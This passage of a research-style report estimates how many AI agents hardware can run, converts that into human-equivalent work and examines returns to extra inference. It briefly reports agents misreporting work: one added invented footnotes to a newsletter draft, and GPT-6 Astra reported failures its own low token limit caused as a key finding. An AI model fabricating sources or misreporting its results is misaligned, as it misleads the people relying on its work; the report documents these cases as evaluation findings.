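| Leading company's revenue in 2026 | $45 billion | Anthropic at an annualised $30 billion by the end of March |
| Size of the leading model, early 2027 | Equivalent to a dense model of 10 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion in total for Kimi K3, the largest open model discussed here |

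The forecast of chip supply was good, but its figure of 40 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2026 is probably too low. Epoch AI found that total 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would become 52 million a year later. Revenue is also higher than forecast.

Dean's forecast was most clearly wrong about power, since chips use nearly twice as much per H100e as expected. Known training runs are also smaller than forecast, although nobody outside the companies knows the size of the 2026 runs. Models may have stayed smaller too. Quilici and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's largest models are in the same size range as Kimi K3. More copies of a smaller model fit on the same chips.

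None of this tests the figure of 1 million superintelligent copies. Dean wrote that the estimates of chip production were relatively independent of the scenario, but the estimates of how a company would use its chips depended heavily on it.

### Counting agents on real hardware

A benchmark can replace most of these assumptions with measurements. The research firm Artificial Analysis released AA-AgentPerf in June 2026 to measure how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. According to the benchmark's methodology, each simulated agent replays a recorded coding session of up to 200 turns in which a model fixed a problem in a public software project. Requests have about 27,000 tokens of context on average and up to 131,000, and the median output is about 150 tokens. The benchmark also reproduces the pauses while an agent runs a tool, which last about a second at the median and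 at most five seconds.

In Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the software doubled the number of agents running at once until the system missed a performance target, then narrowed down the highest number at which the system still met it. For the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the lowest tier required at least 20 tokens per second on 75 percent of requests and a first token within 10 seconds on 95 percent. The middle tier required 60 tokens per second and the highest 180, both with shorter waits for the first token. Systems could use cached prompts, speculative decoding and separate chips for prefill, as commercial services do.

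NVIDIA published these figures for its own hardware at the lowest tier:

| System | Agents per GPU | Agents per megawatt of GPU power |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 57.5 | 61,400 |
| H200 | 1.4 | 2,600 |

One NVIDIA announcement gives the speed for these results as 30 tokens per second, but NVIDIA's other announcement and the benchmark's launch page give 20. The counts probably hold for agents running at a speed somewhere between 20 and 30.

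A GB300 served 41 times as many agents as an H200, though Epoch AI's index puts the ratio at eight. One reason the measured gap is larger is that DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters leave little room for caches on a small H200 server. Another is tuning, since NVIDIA submitted the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis put together the H200 one and warned that it might have more room for improvement. Software for the model was also improving almost daily at the time. The GB300 figure is the better guide to current capacity, and the 41-fold ratio probably understates what the H200 can do.

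The benchmark by Quilici and colleagues provides a check on the GB300 count. Its DeepSeek V4 Pro runs had a median input of 88,000 tokens, about three times AgentPerf's average. A server with eight B300s, which are similar to the GB300, handled 384 sessions at once, or 48 per chip. The benchmark did not search for the most agents a chip could run at a fixed speed, so its result is only roughly comparable to the GB300 count. Still, both results suggest that tens of agents per chip is realistic for this model.

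Counts like these won't stay valid for long, because contexts are growing and longer contexts mean fewer agents per chip. NVIDIA reports that the average prompt on OpenRouter has grown roughly fourfold, and Artificial Analysis plans to extend its sessions to a million tokens. The number of agents per chip also depends heavily on the required speed. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis had stopped using a maximum number of agents as its main result, and it now publishes a curve of total throughput against speed per agent.

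### Epoch AI's count for 2027

In October 2026 Epoch AI used serving measurements to estimate how many agents the world could run on the hardware of the next few years. High-bandwidth memory limits the production of AI chips, so Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from projected shipments of it from 2025 to 2027:

agents = memory shipped ÷ memory in one GB300 × agents per GB300

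Epoch AI treats an agent as one session that runs continuously, like those in Claude Code. At the rates measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents at once. The summary of the full report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives 33 to 171 million for frontier models. Developers don't publish the size of those models, so Epoch AI also based its estimate on the cost of running an agent for an hour.

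If the DeepSeek estimate uses AgentPerf's figure of 57.5 agents per GPU, it implies the equivalent of about 33 million GB300s, each of which would run between one and five frontier agents. The GB300 is a fairly realistic unit because the B300 and GB300 supplied 47 percent of the world's capacity for agents by mid-2026, according to the Epoch AI figures in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*.

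Li and Bye convert agents into working hours by assuming that they never stop. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works 40, so each agent supplies the hours of 4.2 employees:

33 to 171 million agents × 4.2 ≈ 140 to 700 million full-time employees

The 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would supply as many hours as 8 billion human workers. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. This estimate counts only running time, and Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies.

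The count covers all the AI memory in the world, and no single company controls all of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The same share of the frontier estimate would give the three companies 7 to 51 million agents, or fewer if they keep using half their chips for research. Memory shipped late in 2027 will also take time to reach a working datacenter. The supply is uncertain, and Tom's Hardware reports that the manufacturer Micron expects shortages of memory and storage to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

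Li and Bye also calculate how much revenue the agents would have to generate. If only a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, annual revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Divided among a fifth of the frontier agents, that is $9 to $92 per hour that an agent runs, depending on which revenue estimate is paired with which estimate of the number of agents. Revenue at the leading developers has been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

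So either demand grows much faster than it has, or prices fall, or many of the agents sit idle. Falling prices seem the most likely. Epoch AI's study, published ten days earlier, found that the price of a given level of performance had been falling by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. Customers who always want the newest model see less of that drop, but "current prices" are still a poor assumption for the end of 2027. Cheaper tokens would reduce the revenue without changing the number of agents the chips can run.

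### Watts per agent and watts per brain

A gigawatt would supply 50 million human brains at 20 watts each. On the AgentPerf figures it seems to do even better as a supply for agents, since 61,400 agents per megawatt is 61 million per gigawatt, or 16 watts each. That calculation counts only the power of the GPUs and their memory. With everything else included, a 1-gigawatt site has room for about 376,000 GB300s:

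376,000 GPUs × 57.5 agents per GPU ≈ 22 million agents

1 GW ÷ 22 million ≈ 46 W per agent

An agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore needs about twice as much power as a brain, or half as much as a resting body. Other models and chips give very different results. The Kimi K2.6 rows below use the earlier estimates for a GB200 rack, so they are somewhat low for GB300s. The frontier row assumes one to five agents per GPU.

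| Running on 1 GW | Number | Site power for each |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, prompts of 8,000 tokens | 59 million | 17 W |
| Human brains | 50 million | 20 W |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro agents on GB300s | 22 million | 46 W |
| Kimi K2.6 agents, 128,000 tokens, 95 percent cached | 4.2 million | 240 W |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro agents on H200s | 0.8 million | 1,250 W |
| Frontier agents on GB300s, from Epoch AI's range | 0.4 to 2 million | 500 to 2,700 W |

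The frontier figures are the least certain in the table because they are inferred from costs. Couch's estimate from his own use of Claude Code is much lower, at 1,300 Wh a day for two or three agents, or about 65 watts per agent over eight hours. Part of the difference is that his agents spend much of the day waiting for him, while Epoch AI's run continuously.

If the frontier range is right, a 1-gigawatt site can run about as many copies at once as a large city has people. Amodei's imagined country of 50 million would need 26 to 130 gigawatts. The lower figure is about as much power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 require.

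Each copy of a good open model already runs on roughly as much power as a person, which was far from true one chip generation earlier. This comparison of power use doesn't measure how much each agent gets done.

### The four methods on one site

The original counts are based on different amounts of hardware, so the table below also applies every method to the same 1-gigawatt site. The site's 376,000 GB300s perform about 7.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 40 percent utilisation. For the training-cluster method, the site spends 100 days training a dense model on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Davidson used. This is enough to train a model of 7.3 trillion parameters on 147 trillion tokens. The bandwidth row uses Dean's model of 10 trillion parameters and his compressed cache.

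| Method | Main assumption | Original count | Count for the 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing the training cluster | Chips work as hard in inference as in training | 520,000, after training on 15 trillion tokens | 5 million at 10 tokens per second |
| Dividing by a brain's FLOP/s | A copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and memory is never short | 116,000, on the cluster for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP | 750,000 (7,500 to 75 million over Carlsmith's range) |
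| Dividing memory bandwidth | Chips use their full bandwidth, and contexts average 20,000 tokens | 1 million, on 6 percent of one company's 2027 fleet | 2.9 million at 30 tokens per second |
| Measured serving, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Real work resembles the benchmark's coding sessions | 1.9 billion, on memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 | 22 million at 20 to 30 tokens per second |
| Measured serving, frontier models | Costs reveal how much hardware an agent uses | 33 to 171 million, on the same memory | 0.4 to 2 million |

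The highest original count is about 16,000 times the lowest. Hardware accounts for a factor of roughly 570, since the 1.9 billion agents run on the world's new chips and the 116,000 copies run on one training cluster. The remaining factor of about 29 is the ratio of Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's compute to the compute one DeepSeek agent uses.

On equal hardware, the central results differ by up to a factor of about 60, mostly because they assume different model sizes. The site runs between 11 and 58 DeepSeek agents for every frontier agent. A developer could narrow that range by publishing how many sessions of its best model one rack serves.

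## Converting running copies into human-equivalent work

Tokens are a better starting point than running copies for estimating human-equivalent work, because they measure what a site produces regardless of how many sessions share the output. The number of copies depends on the speed the operator chooses, and the work each copy does varies widely. One session may answer a question about a recipe in four seconds, while another spends all night on a software bug and gets it wrong. A million agents therefore can't be counted as a million workers. The next step is to work out how many tokens match a person's day of work.

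### Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the chips it used to serve its models. Epoch divided the tokens GPT-5 writes in a day by the tokens that correspond to one person's working day. The estimate applies only to tasks the model can already do.

Epoch AI estimated the daily tokens in two ways. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e, with 44 percent of them running models for users, and those 480,000 could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, this gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The other approach starts from ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion messages a day. Epoch AI assumed an average of 4,000 tokens for each and added a quarter for businesses that connect their own software to the model:

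4 × 10⁹ messages × 4,000 tokens × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens per day

Mixing the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI compared this with the 35 trillion tokens a day that Google's models processed, but the check is weak because Google's count includes input tokens.

For a person's working day, Epoch AI first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that is 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens:

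19 × 10¹² ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

This treats a GPT-5 token as worth the same as a token of human thought. The second method avoids that assumption by using tests from METR, a nonprofit that times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of work takes 800,000 to 8 million. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by those figures gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

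Epoch AI combined the methods and got a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the METR-based range, so the thinking-speed method seems to have mainly raised the upper end. No single exchange rate between human and model tokens fits every task. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

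The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom. These inputs account for most of the width:

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total computing stock | 0.8 million H100e | 1.4 million H100e | 1.75 |
| Utilisation in inference | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| Active parameters in GPT-5 | 50 billion | 300 billion | 6 |
| Tokens that match one person's day | 240,000 | 8 million | 33 |

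The last row matters most, and better information about OpenAI's chips wouldn't narrow its range. If every input were at its extreme, the overall range would span a factor of about 2,000, but that is unlikely. The message count also gives a separate check on the number of tokens.

Epoch AI also compared its token-based estimate of 7 million digital workers with the result of an older method, which divides computing power by that of a human brain. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, 10²⁵ FLOP a day supports about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls this "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate, but the ratio of 7 million to 100,000 is 70. A ratio of 500 would require 50 million digital workers, which neither method produces. Even 70 is too high, because the 100,000 are brains running day and night, while the 7 million are equivalent to people working eight hours a day. On equal hours, the ratio is a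 little over 20.

### From a million agents to working hours

Epoch AI's 7 million already includes a correction for hours worked, because it is based on an eight-hour day. Chips run for 24 hours, so a stream of tokens that keeps pace with one person counts as three workers. Li and Bye's later count of agents uses a factor of 4.2, because people also take weekends off. Multiplying the 7 million by either factor would count the same hours twice.

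The other corrections mostly lower the result. An agent that fails uses tokens without finishing the task, and someone has to check whether it failed. Agents also generate no tokens while they wait for a test or search to finish. And most jobs include parts that the model can't do at all.

Take a 1-gigawatt site with 1 million frontier agents, which is within the range of 0.4 to 2 million calculated earlier, and let each write 30 tokens per second. Their tasks would each take a person one hour. An attempt uses 300,000 tokens, near the middle of the range for GPT-5, and writing them takes 10,000 seconds, or 2.78 hours. Suppose also that

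- waiting for tools adds 20 percent to the time
- 60 percent of attempts succeed, and agents can retry the rest with the same chance
- a person needs 15 minutes to check each attempt
- the site serves an industry of 1 million people, and the model can do 30 percent of their work.

These four assumptions are only illustrative.

| Correction | Calculation | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies | | 1,000,000 |
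| Hours worked | × 168 ÷ 40 | 4,200,000 |
| Speed on the task | ÷ 2.78 | 1,510,000 |
| Waiting on tools | ÷ 1.2 | 1,260,000 |
| Failed attempts | × 0.6 | 756,000 |
| Share of the job | At most 30% of 1 million jobs | 300,000 |
| Human checking | − 125,000 people | 175,000 |

Because the agents can do only 30 percent of the job, the industry has 300,000 workers' worth of suitable tasks to give them, and more than half of the site's capacity would go unused there. Even if the agents did those tasks instantly, each person's output could rise by at most 43 percent (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). To complete 12 million tasks a week, the agents need 20 million attempts, and checking those attempts takes 5 million hours, the full-time work of 125,000 people.

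In a larger industry the ceiling wouldn't matter, and the site would free the time of about 440,000 people. That figure would rise to 1.3 million if each attempt took 100,000 tokens and fall to 130,000 if each took a million.

Success and checking decide whether the agents save any time at all:

minutes saved per attempt = success rate × human minutes for the task − minutes of checking

In the example, the saving is 0.6 × 60 − 15 = 21 minutes. If checking took 36 minutes, or if only a quarter of attempts succeeded, the saving would be zero, and extra copies would only give people more to check.

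Checking also reduces the model's cost advantage. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, while an engineer would earn $50 to $100. If the engineer spends 15 minutes checking each attempt and 60 percent of attempts succeed, a finished task costs 43 to 75 percent of what the engineer would earn for doing it alone. Most of that cost is the engineer's pay, so cheaper tokens would reduce it only slightly.

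### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how often agents succeed. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It is often mistaken for how long the model can work by itself. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

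METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models precisely. In May 2026 METR listed the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A higher figure for a newer model would therefore be weak evidence of how much better that model is.

A 50 percent success rate is low for work that someone else will rely on, so METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which is always shorter because models fail more often on longer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that the 80 percent horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months. Even 80 percent is modest for a job with many steps. If ten tasks must all go right and nobody corrects mistakes, a model that succeeds at each task 80 percent of the time completes the whole sequence about 11 percent of the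 time. A model that succeeds at each task 50 percent of the time completes it about 0.1 percent of the time.

The horizons also come from fairly well-defined software tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites METR's finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen. A five-hour horizon could shrink to three minutes, although it would still grow at about the same rate.

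### Tests on whole pieces of work

OpenAI tried to cover a wider range of work with *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Within months, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts, according to Epoch AI, yet the economic effects of AI remained small.

This gap led Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, to try handing over parts of his own job in February 2026. He asked agents to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, write a newsletter article from supplied data, and publish a finished article on two sites. They failed at all three. Ho gave about 40 comments on the newsletter article over two rounds and still thought it would be easier to start again. In the publishing task, the agent had already added invented footnotes throughout the draft when its cursor stopped over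 the button that would have sent it to more than 10,000 subscribers. The draft was not sent, but Ho had to supervise the agent as it worked.

Epoch AI expanded the test that autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, datacenter research and research design. Each of the six models got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

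The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) don't conclude that the work is 65 percent automated. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output if it had come from a person, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A checker who read only the conclusions could easily have missed the mistake, so 15 minutes of checking may be too little for work like this.

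In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch AI's work. None met the standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index of general capability.

One small research organisation can't represent the whole economy, and its staff were judging how well machines do the staff's own jobs. The choice of tasks also lowers the October scores, because a test that drops tasks once models can do them will keep showing that models fall short. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

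AI systems succeed less often on paid freelance work, but their success rate is clearly rising. The newsletter Import AI (2026), written by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on entire online projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. Fable 5 achieved the July result, compared with 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. When about one project in six succeeds, agents save time only if checking an attempt takes less than a sixth of the time a person would need to do the project.

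### More code, fewer finished products

If agents write quickly and people check slowly, activity should grow faster than finished output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They combined data on the developers' activity with records of their AI use across three generations of tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40 percent. The cumulative increase was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases by 30 percent. They also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

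Their explanation is that human steps limit the whole process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with that elasticity shows how strong the limit can be:

output = (a × A⁻³ + (1 − a) × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the work that AI speeds up, H is the human work around it, and a is the weight of the AI-assisted part. A and H both start at 1. If a is 0.57, raising A by 180 percent raises output by 30 percent, as in the data, while raising A without limit raises output by only 32 percent in total. This version is simplified and its weight was chosen to fit, but it shows why the number of copies can grow a hundredfold with little effect on what a company ships.

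Code review is one of the human steps. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied pull requests, the proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging, from 802 developers at a company with a "2x" mandate. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests drew about 9 percent more human comments than the same author's other pull requests that month, and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to the merge.

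*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) seems to contradict this, as it found that agents' changes merge faster on average than people's. It suggests that agents' changes may be narrower and so easier to assess. The comparison by He and colleagues is better evidence of how much effort checking takes because it adjusts for author and size. Both studies found that reviewers have more to say about agents' work. In the study that found faster merging, four of the five agents drew more comments than people did.

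### Whether companies will adapt

Perhaps these results mainly show that companies still organise work around human speed. The company that He and colleagues studied had already begun to change how it reviewed code. The share of its pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically. Human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept up with the extra code by letting more of it skip human review.

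Quality did not visibly decline. AI-written changes merged at the same rate as others, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. If other companies can do the same, the correction for checking will shrink. Cutting it from 15 minutes to 3 in the worked example would raise the saving per attempt from 21 minutes to 33. But counting reversals captures only mistakes that someone noticed and chose to undo, so it would miss code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

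Adaptation seems likely to reduce the delay in review, and the elasticity of 0.25 may rise as companies reorganise. It is less likely to raise the flat usage in the app marketplaces, where the limit may be how many apps people want. Removing one limit can also expose another. Epoch AI's staff prepare questions before recording a podcast, and Ho points out that if a model wrote better questions, the limit would become the host's ability to understand them and ask good follow-ups. He forecast that AI would reach an even chance of managing each of his three test tasks on dates from late 2027 to early 2029, but he expected to keep his job for several years after that.

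## Testing whether more inference on one problem gives better results

Converting copies into workers gives an estimate of how many tasks a site can finish, assuming the model's ability is fixed. The operator could instead use the same tokens on fewer, harder problems. A site with 1 million agents could make 100 attempts at each of 10,000 problems. The extra attempts help only if the model has a real chance of finding an answer that a single attempt would miss, and if someone can recognise that answer.

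### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model can use more inference on one problem in two ways. It can reason for longer in a single attempt, trying ideas and correcting mistakes before it answers, or it can make many separate attempts, from which a program or a person selects one.

Repeated attempts run in parallel finish much sooner than one long attempt. At 30 tokens per second, one attempt of 10 million tokens takes almost four days, while 100 simultaneous attempts of 100,000 tokens each take just under an hour. Repeated attempts also start from the same prompt, so the chips can share its cache and work in large batches. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that this makes them cheaper than the same number of chat requests. In one long attempt, however, later steps can build on earlier ones.

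### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Researchers call the share of problems that at least one attempt solves coverage. For a single problem, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a 2 percent chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

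| Attempts | p = 2% | p = 0.1% | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 18% | 1% | 0 |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 0 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 0 |

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using a benchmark's average score for p is a common mistake. Suppose a model has a 4 percent chance of solving each problem in half of a test and no chance on the rest. Its average score is 2 percent. After 100 attempts per problem, its expected coverage is 49 percent, not the 87 percent the formula gives when p is 2 percent, and more attempts can't raise it above 50 percent.

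Some models seem to have no chance of solving certain problems. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia models, a family of small open models, 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and the models solved none. 10,000 failures on a problem show only that p is probably below 0.03 percent, but for most purposes that is effectively zero.

Attempts can also share an error, for example when a model has learned a false fact or always misreads the same sentence. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved, the two runs together should have solved about 11 different problems, but they solved eight because four of the problems were solved in both runs.

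Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* took this further with 32 runs of GPT-5 on the wider FrontierMath set. The results ruled out the possibility that GPT-5 would solve many more problems with 100 more attempts. Even with runs from many models pooled, Epoch AI expected the share of problems solved at least once to level off below 70 percent for the models of 2025, though a better model can raise that ceiling.

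### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

Coverage only matters if someone can pick out the successful attempt. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f).

With p at 2 percent and f at 5 percent, only 29 percent of the accepted answers are right. Lowering f to 0.1 percent raises that share to 95 percent. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so more attempts can't make up for a poor checker.

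Brown and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs when given one attempt at each, and 56 percent at least once when given 250. The best published system at the time fixed 43 percent in a single attempt. The bugs varied widely in difficulty for the model. If every attempt at every bug had a 15.9 percent chance of success, ten attempts would have been enough to fix 82 percent of them at least once.

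Repeated attempts could also be cheaper than a stronger model. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6 percent of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7 percent for $51. Both comparisons count a bug as fixed if any attempt passes the benchmark's tests. Those tests came with the real fix, and a developer with a new bug often has no such tests.

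For mathematics problems without an automatic checker, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and using a second model to score the answers. With Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. The share that the best selection method got right rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer appears 2 percent of the time and one wrong answer appears 10 percent of the time, more attempts only make the wrong answer more certain to win.

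Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led Llama 3 8B to right answers on grade-school problems. More than 90 percent were sound, so few of the right answers were lucky guesses, and a better checker could have recognized and rewarded the sound reasoning. Automatic tests can also be wrong. Tests for 11.3 percent of SWE-bench Lite problems gave different verdicts on the same code, and tests for 35 of 122 other programming problems rejected some solutions listed as correct.

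### Spending the budget where it helps

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked how to divide a fixed inference budget. They trained versions of a Google model, PaLM 2-S*, to revise their own answers or to score each step of a solution. They sorted 500 competition mathematics problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

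On easier problems, the first answer was often nearly right, and revising it worked better than starting again. Harder problems benefited more from separate attempts, which could try different approaches. By choosing the method to suit the difficulty, Snell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with about a quarter of the compute. This saving doesn't count the compute used to judge difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem.

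They also compared the smaller model with one about 14 times as large, giving both the same total compute for training and inference. By the usual rules of 6 FLOP per parameter for a training token and 2 for an inference token, the small model can then spend

14 + 39 × (training tokens ÷ inference tokens)

times as much inference on each answer as it otherwise would. If a model writes as many tokens over its lifetime as it trained on, the factor is 53. If it writes ten times as many, the factor is only about 18, so a busy service gains less from choosing a small model and letting it think longer. The smaller model won on problems that it could already solve some of the time. On the hardest ones, extra inference brought very little, and training a larger model was the better use of compute.

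Later work found bigger effects on similar tests. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model could beat a 405-billion-parameter one on 500 mathematics problems, but that the best method depended heavily on the model, the scorer and the difficulty. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found no method that was always best. With the right method for each type of model, results kept improving as inference compute increased. These tests cover reasoning problems with short, definite answers, so they provide little evidence about tasks where the model lacks knowledge.

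### What o3 paid for, and what later models made cheap

In December 2024, OpenAI showed how far a developer could push inference on a single test, ARC-AGI-1. In each of its puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent on 100 private puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5 percent with 1,024. The larger run used 172 times as much compute and roughly halved the failures. At ARC Prize's current prices, each of the 12 or so additional puzzles solved cost about $38,000, while people solved the puzzles for around $5 each.

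These prices are uncertain because OpenAI never sold the preview. Ord (2025) noted that ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the smaller run from $20 per puzzle to $200. ARC Prize later lowered it to $26, using the price of another model, o3-pro. The compute ratio of 172 is more reliable than the dollar figures.

| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
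| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | November 2025 | 87.5% | about $44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

The November 2025 figures come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), which uses an assumed cost for Deep Think, Google's setting for longer reasoning. ARC Prize verified the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

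Spending more on the same generation of model gave similar returns in both years. o3 gained 12 points by going from six samples to 1,024, at about 170 times the cost, and Google's models gained 12 or 13 points at about 90 times the cost. Using a better model helped far more, as Gemini 3.1 Pro beat o3's 1,024-sample run at nearly 1/9,000 of the cost. ARC Prize said in 2024 that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to o3's score.

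Some of this improvement may be specific to the puzzles. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on most of the public training puzzles, and later developers had even longer to prepare for the format. Even with its largest inference budget, o3 failed about 9 percent of 400 public puzzles that people find straightforward.

### Open mathematics problems at a fixed price

The best recent evidence with stated budgets comes from mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a program checks every step, so there is almost no doubt about whether an answer is right.

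Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

A pricing problem led to an unplanned test of a larger budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the testers used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 went on to around $560. In one of them, Astra disproved a third conjecture for $405, though the official score excludes this result. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total to five.

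| Attempts by GPT-6 Astra | Approximate total cost | Conjectures solved |
|---|---|---|
| One per conjecture, up to $300 | $20,000 | 2 |
| One per conjecture, up to about $560 | $37,000 | 3 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 |

Spending eleven times as much money solved two and a half times as many conjectures, raising the average cost per conjecture from about $10,000 to $44,000. This comparison slightly understates what the larger budget can achieve, because some of the money went to solving the same conjectures again. Quoting only the price of a successful attempt hides the rise in average cost. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, calls one result fantastic for $2,000 but adds that a fair price includes the failed attempts and some of the cost of developing the model.

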